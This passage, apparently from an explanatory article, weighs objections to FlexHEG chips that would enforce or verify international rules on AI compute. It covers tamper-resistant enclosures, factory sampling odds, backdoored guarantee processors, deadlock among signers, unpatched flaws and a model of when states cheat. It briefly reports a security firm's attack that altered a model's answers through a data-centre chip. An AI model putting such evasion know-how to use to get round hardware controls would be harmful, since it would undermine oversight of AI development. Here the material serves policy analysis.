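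Ansari lists other questions that a group of signers would have to settle, including who chooses the members, how they manage their keys and what happens if one doesn't respond. Some proposals require several countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip remotely, but Ansari found none that worked this out in detail.

### Objections, and what the proponents reply

**Physical attack.** The owner of a FlexHEG chip keeps it on their own premises and may be a state with excellent laboratories. Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking claims, since anyone cheating on a large scale would have to open many devices without being noticed. Enforcing rules is harder and requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the tampering succeeds.

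Tampering could also happen in the factory, so Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices thoroughly. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That would deter someone who needed thousands of chips to train a forbidden model. But stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the tests would have a 0.1% chance of catching.

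Petrie and Aarne hope to save time by converting a part that servers already have, such as the network controller or the small computer that manages the server. Attackers already target parts like these. The security firm Eclypsium altered a model's answers on an Nvidia platform through access to a data processing unit, a chip that helps run data centres, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack worked only with certain protections switched off, and Nvidia says strong memory protections block it. A converted part would need those protections permanently on.

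A group of approvers could collude against one state, so proponents suggest giving that state a veto. A veto does not help if the country that designed the guarantee processor built in a backdoor. For states that cannot agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, each made by a different bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

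*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by recording hashes of the data entering and leaving a whole cluster, using optical fibre splitters and other standard parts. The design is still conceptual. It is meant to check what a cluster did, so it would not replace a chip that prevents rule violations.

**Deadlock.** The proponents rely on extensions and the fallback ruleset to keep chips running when signers disagree. Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility that AI development should stop if a major state withholds its consent, because the risks affect everyone. That would be easier to defend if research ran on separate chips from hospitals and other essential services, so that only research stopped.

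States that control the rules could agree to use them for censorship or to protect their own companies. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, keep it out of personal devices and write the permitted purposes into national law. They would also like the chip to reject certain kinds of future rules. However, they admit that nobody knows how to express "do not disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a computer.

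The licensing proposal is more practical. If a licence from any one of seven states is enough to run a chip, the chip stops only if all seven refuse. This protects owners well against political pressure, but one friendly government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

**Unpatched flaws.** Joint approval could delay urgent security fixes, and a state exploiting a flaw would have a reason to withhold its signature. Aarne and Petrie propose that early firmware expire after about a month, so that fixes reach every chip quickly once signed. Proponents also hope to have fewer flaws to fix. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the idea, cites a US military research project as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. But researchers found dozens of previously unknown bugs in Caliptra's open-source code in 2026.

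Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an agreement. They give the current balance of power a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of *W*, and losing or a catastrophe a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins, a state gains by cheating when *W*(1 − *p*)*q* is greater than 1. With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 10%, a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning. If it valued winning at 2, a 56% chance would be enough.

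A state that alone knew of a flaw could gain such odds, because its rivals' chips would still enforce the rules. If the chips only verified claims, the rivals could abandon the agreement as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, if verification were enough to deal with the risks. This is a substantial concession, because verification needs much less joint control over what the chips may do.

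**Vendor cooperation.** Nvidia opposes kill switches and has little reason to let other parties restrict its chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not direct the government to require new hardware for location checks. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US policy institute IFP, argues that the added hardware is worthwhile because verifying AI work by cryptography alone still takes far too much computation. Petrie argues that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

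Petrie and Aarne also estimate that outsiders could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million by modifying the network controller. In their preferred design, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the approvers would not have to trust the chip's firmware. Nvidia could still use a firmware update to slow the chip down, but not to let it communicate without going through the guarantee processor. Even so, they expect that installing the new part in major data centres would take substantial help from the chip's designer or the data centre's operator.
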